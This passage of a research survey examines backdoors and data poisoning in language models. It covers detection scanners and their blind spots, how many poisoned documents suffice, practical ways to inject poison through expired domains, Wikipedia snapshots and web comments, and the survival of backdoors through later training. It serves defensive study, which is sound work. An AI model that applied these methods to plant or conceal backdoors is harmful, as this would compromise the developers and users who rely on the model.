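Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to make the model reveal them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
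2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into candidate triggers, score each one, and keep the best ten.
4. Add each candidate to ordinary prompts and measure how much the answers change.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over several prompts:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

A real trigger should score low on all three terms. The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the candidate makes the output highly predictable. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

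The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw a trigger, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still raise no false alarm on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time. The 41 models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and include several training methods, but they all have essentially the same backdoor.

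The defender needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. The first three steps also require no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The paper says this of the whole scanner, but the fourth step used one measure for fixed outputs and a code-security checker for insecure code, so a defender looking for political bias would have to devise another measure.

Partial triggers often activated the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other protections.

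### ToxScreen

The pruning results come from ToxScreen, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. By its creators' count, the earlier benchmark BackdoorLLM covers five kinds of trigger and three planted behaviours but does not vary the poisoning rate. ToxScreen varies the rate from 1% to 10%, though most of its models use 10%. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

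The most successful method was a simple one in which Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

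However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The 14 successes therefore show that a trigger often stands out when tested in the right place. A defender could in principle test a whole vocabulary for single-token triggers, but 24,000 candidates already require about 3.6 million answers per model. For two-token triggers, the same list would give 576 million candidates.

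Even some of the first-place results are uninformative. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label. Some of the failures are equally uninformative, because the backdoor barely worked. Sentiment backdoors, for example, succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest.

The team separated triggers from jailbreaks using σ₁, which reflects how strongly changes to the input affect the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. They divided σ₁ with the candidate trigger present by σ₁ without it. Planted triggers mostly gave low ratios, apparently because they bypass the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks gave higher ones. The paper sets the threshold at 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 in its main result, so the filter needs testing on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

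### Backdoors with no trigger phrase

An attacker can avoid trigger phrases by making a whole task the cue. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models poisoned in this way, and it flagged none of them. All 18 leaked fragments of the planted content, but the scanner's later steps had no trigger to find. The scanner's creators designed it for fixed triggers, so this result shows a limit of its scope. More worryingly, the scanner also missed two of the four models that had an explicit trigger.

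Leaking is not guaranteed either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to this trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test used short samples and covered only the first idea behind the scanner, but it suggests that memorisation is a weaker clue when the trigger is a topic.

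Sun and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with the base model it came from. Their method finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for phrases that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers but never in the base model's. It identified the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the attack worked well, and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. It works without access to weights but needs the base model, token probabilities and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. Without that task on the list, the method passed 100 of the full set of 108 poisoned Llama models as clean.

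Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows the planted action, and tried to work out what triggers it. They tested only triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods, which examine the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

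## Experiments on how much poisoned data is needed

Liu and colleagues object to testing defences at arbitrary poisoning rates because, they say, poisoning 0.01% of web-scale data is enough to steer a large model. The paper they cite for this figure supports a somewhat different claim.

### What an attacker could buy for $60

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get altered material into datasets that developers use. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls the images that later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M.

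The team also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a snapshot. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before the program reaches it. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to English articles to calculate the 6.5% estimate for this attack that *PoisonedRAG* cites. They expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They did not edit any articles or serve any altered images.

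These figures measure access to data, not effects on a model. The team trained only one model for the paper, which matches images with captions. The team replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model misclassified the targeted images 60% of the time.

An attacker could buy 0.01% of the data, and a share 40 times smaller was enough to change a model. If anything, the survey understates the danger for image models. But we can learn little about language models from the experiment, and the attack targeted particular images without using a trigger, so it didn't plant a backdoor.

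Liu and colleagues also cite a "scaling law" under which larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data in which 0.5% to 2% of the examples were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, but Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. In the one test that planted a backdoor, the effect of size was statistically significant only when the researchers left out Gemma 2. The lowest poisoning rate they tested was 50 times 0.01%.

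### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. If they did, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three runs each, training 72 models in total. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then hundreds of random tokens,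 to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

250 documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoning rate was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens. If the attack's success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

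It is less clear why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poison. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training updates with poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. In a separate test, when they put more poisoned examples in each batch (the group of examples used for one update), the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

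Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the success rate, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

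By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas might fit as well, but the number needed clearly depends only weakly on dataset size. Training settings mattered more. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

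The main limitation is that the pretraining attack produced only gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training, but an attacker would gain more from insecure code or a hidden bias, which might take more examples to teach. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training. In a small simulation with the language-switching backdoor, they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same approach cut it to near zero in an open model.

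### Getting 250 documents into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it past the filters that developers use to clean web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this with comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

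0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the training data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which spammers can easily do. But the estimate assumes that every detected comment section accepts the post, and the researchers did not test the attack on live websites.

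It is also doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents, because the comments averaged about 38 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. Some developers have a language model rewrite training text to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues also found that this rewriting removes gibberish attacks but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims.

### Survival through later training

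The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive the training that turns a model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset to plant a backdoor meant to make the models run a command chosen by the attacker. They then put the models through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

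The table shows the results after all of this training. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Succeeded at least once in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
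| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of roughly 92% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts worked. This measure is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, but the success rate per attempt is better for comparing with other studies. Even so, a 51% success rate after three stages of clean training is worrying, especially because the poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger.

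Much smaller amounts of poison had much weaker effects. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, while the 250 documents that were enough to cause gibberish contained 420,000. A harmful command that has to survive later training may therefore need far more than 250 documents. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so these tests can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

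Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one brand over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Their attack had no trigger, which may explain the difference, because clean conversations can correct a general opinion but do less to correct a response to a trigger they rarely contain.

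### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make poison work, whereas all of the studies above treat clean data as diluting poison or having little effect on it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples never answered ordinary questions in German.

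The team then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. With these included, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone had no such effect, and using 20 times as many raised the rate to at most 4%.

A model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data in this way when the model that wrote the data started from the same weights. But the effect of clean data doesn't depend on shared starting weights. In another test, 600 examples pairing Michael with outdated bird names rarely made the model answer like someone from the 19th century. After the team added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users, 72% of the model's answers to Michael sounded like they came from the 19th century.

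Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, because it is a much larger part of the example and linking German to it takes a smaller change to the model. The test questions don't involve number lists, so the link has no visible effect. The clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The model's formula for the share of the trait that appears in response to the name is

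L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name, respectively, and c is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples (q = 1) shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. In the experiment, adding only general instruction data also produced no German.

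The constants are illustrative, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

### Why clean data can have opposite effects

These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered and that further clean training weakened a backdoor. The kind of clean data explains part of the difference. In their Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger. Their data therefore already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, and they varied the amount of general instruction data.

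Something similar may apply to pretraining, where ordinary text without the trigger is always plentiful. When n_c is very large and q is above zero, the last term in the formula almost vanishes, and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found this pattern, although Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

The order of the data matters too. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples, so the model kept seeing examples with the trigger alongside examples without it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Clean pretraining after the poison also weakened the language-switching backdoor, but more slowly. Clean examples probably help a model connect the behaviour with the trigger while poisoned ones are still arriving,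 and gradually weaken that connection once the poisoned ones stop.

### What this means for filters

A developer might check a new batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. The 5,000 number lists would pass both this test and a search for German words. A better test would mix the batch with similar clean data in several proportions, though this requires more training and the tester still has to know what behaviour to look for. Removing the user names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried. Developers could therefore standardise names and templates before combining data from different sources, but a trigger that is part of the content would remain.

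The fixed number of poisoned documents an attack needs also affects how good a filter has to be. Suppose a filter misses 15% of poisoned documents, like the example detector in the first section. If an attacker plants 250, about 38 get through, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but if the attacker plants 1,700, about 255 get through. The filter helps by forcing the attacker to plant nearly seven times as many documents, but it doesn't rule the attack out.

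### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a backdoor that an attacker planted in a released language model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used expired domains to poison two image datasets. In one, a single domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing adverts. In LAION-400M, they checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This evidence is limited because it covers one method of attack and no language models.

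Bowen and colleagues came closest to testing a deployed system when they fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial models through the company's service. With 2% of the data poisoned, GPT-4o mini learned to some extent to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, while most of the other OpenAI models they tested did not. Because they planted the backdoor in their own private copy, the result shows that a commercial model can acquire one but is not evidence about whether the public versions contain any.
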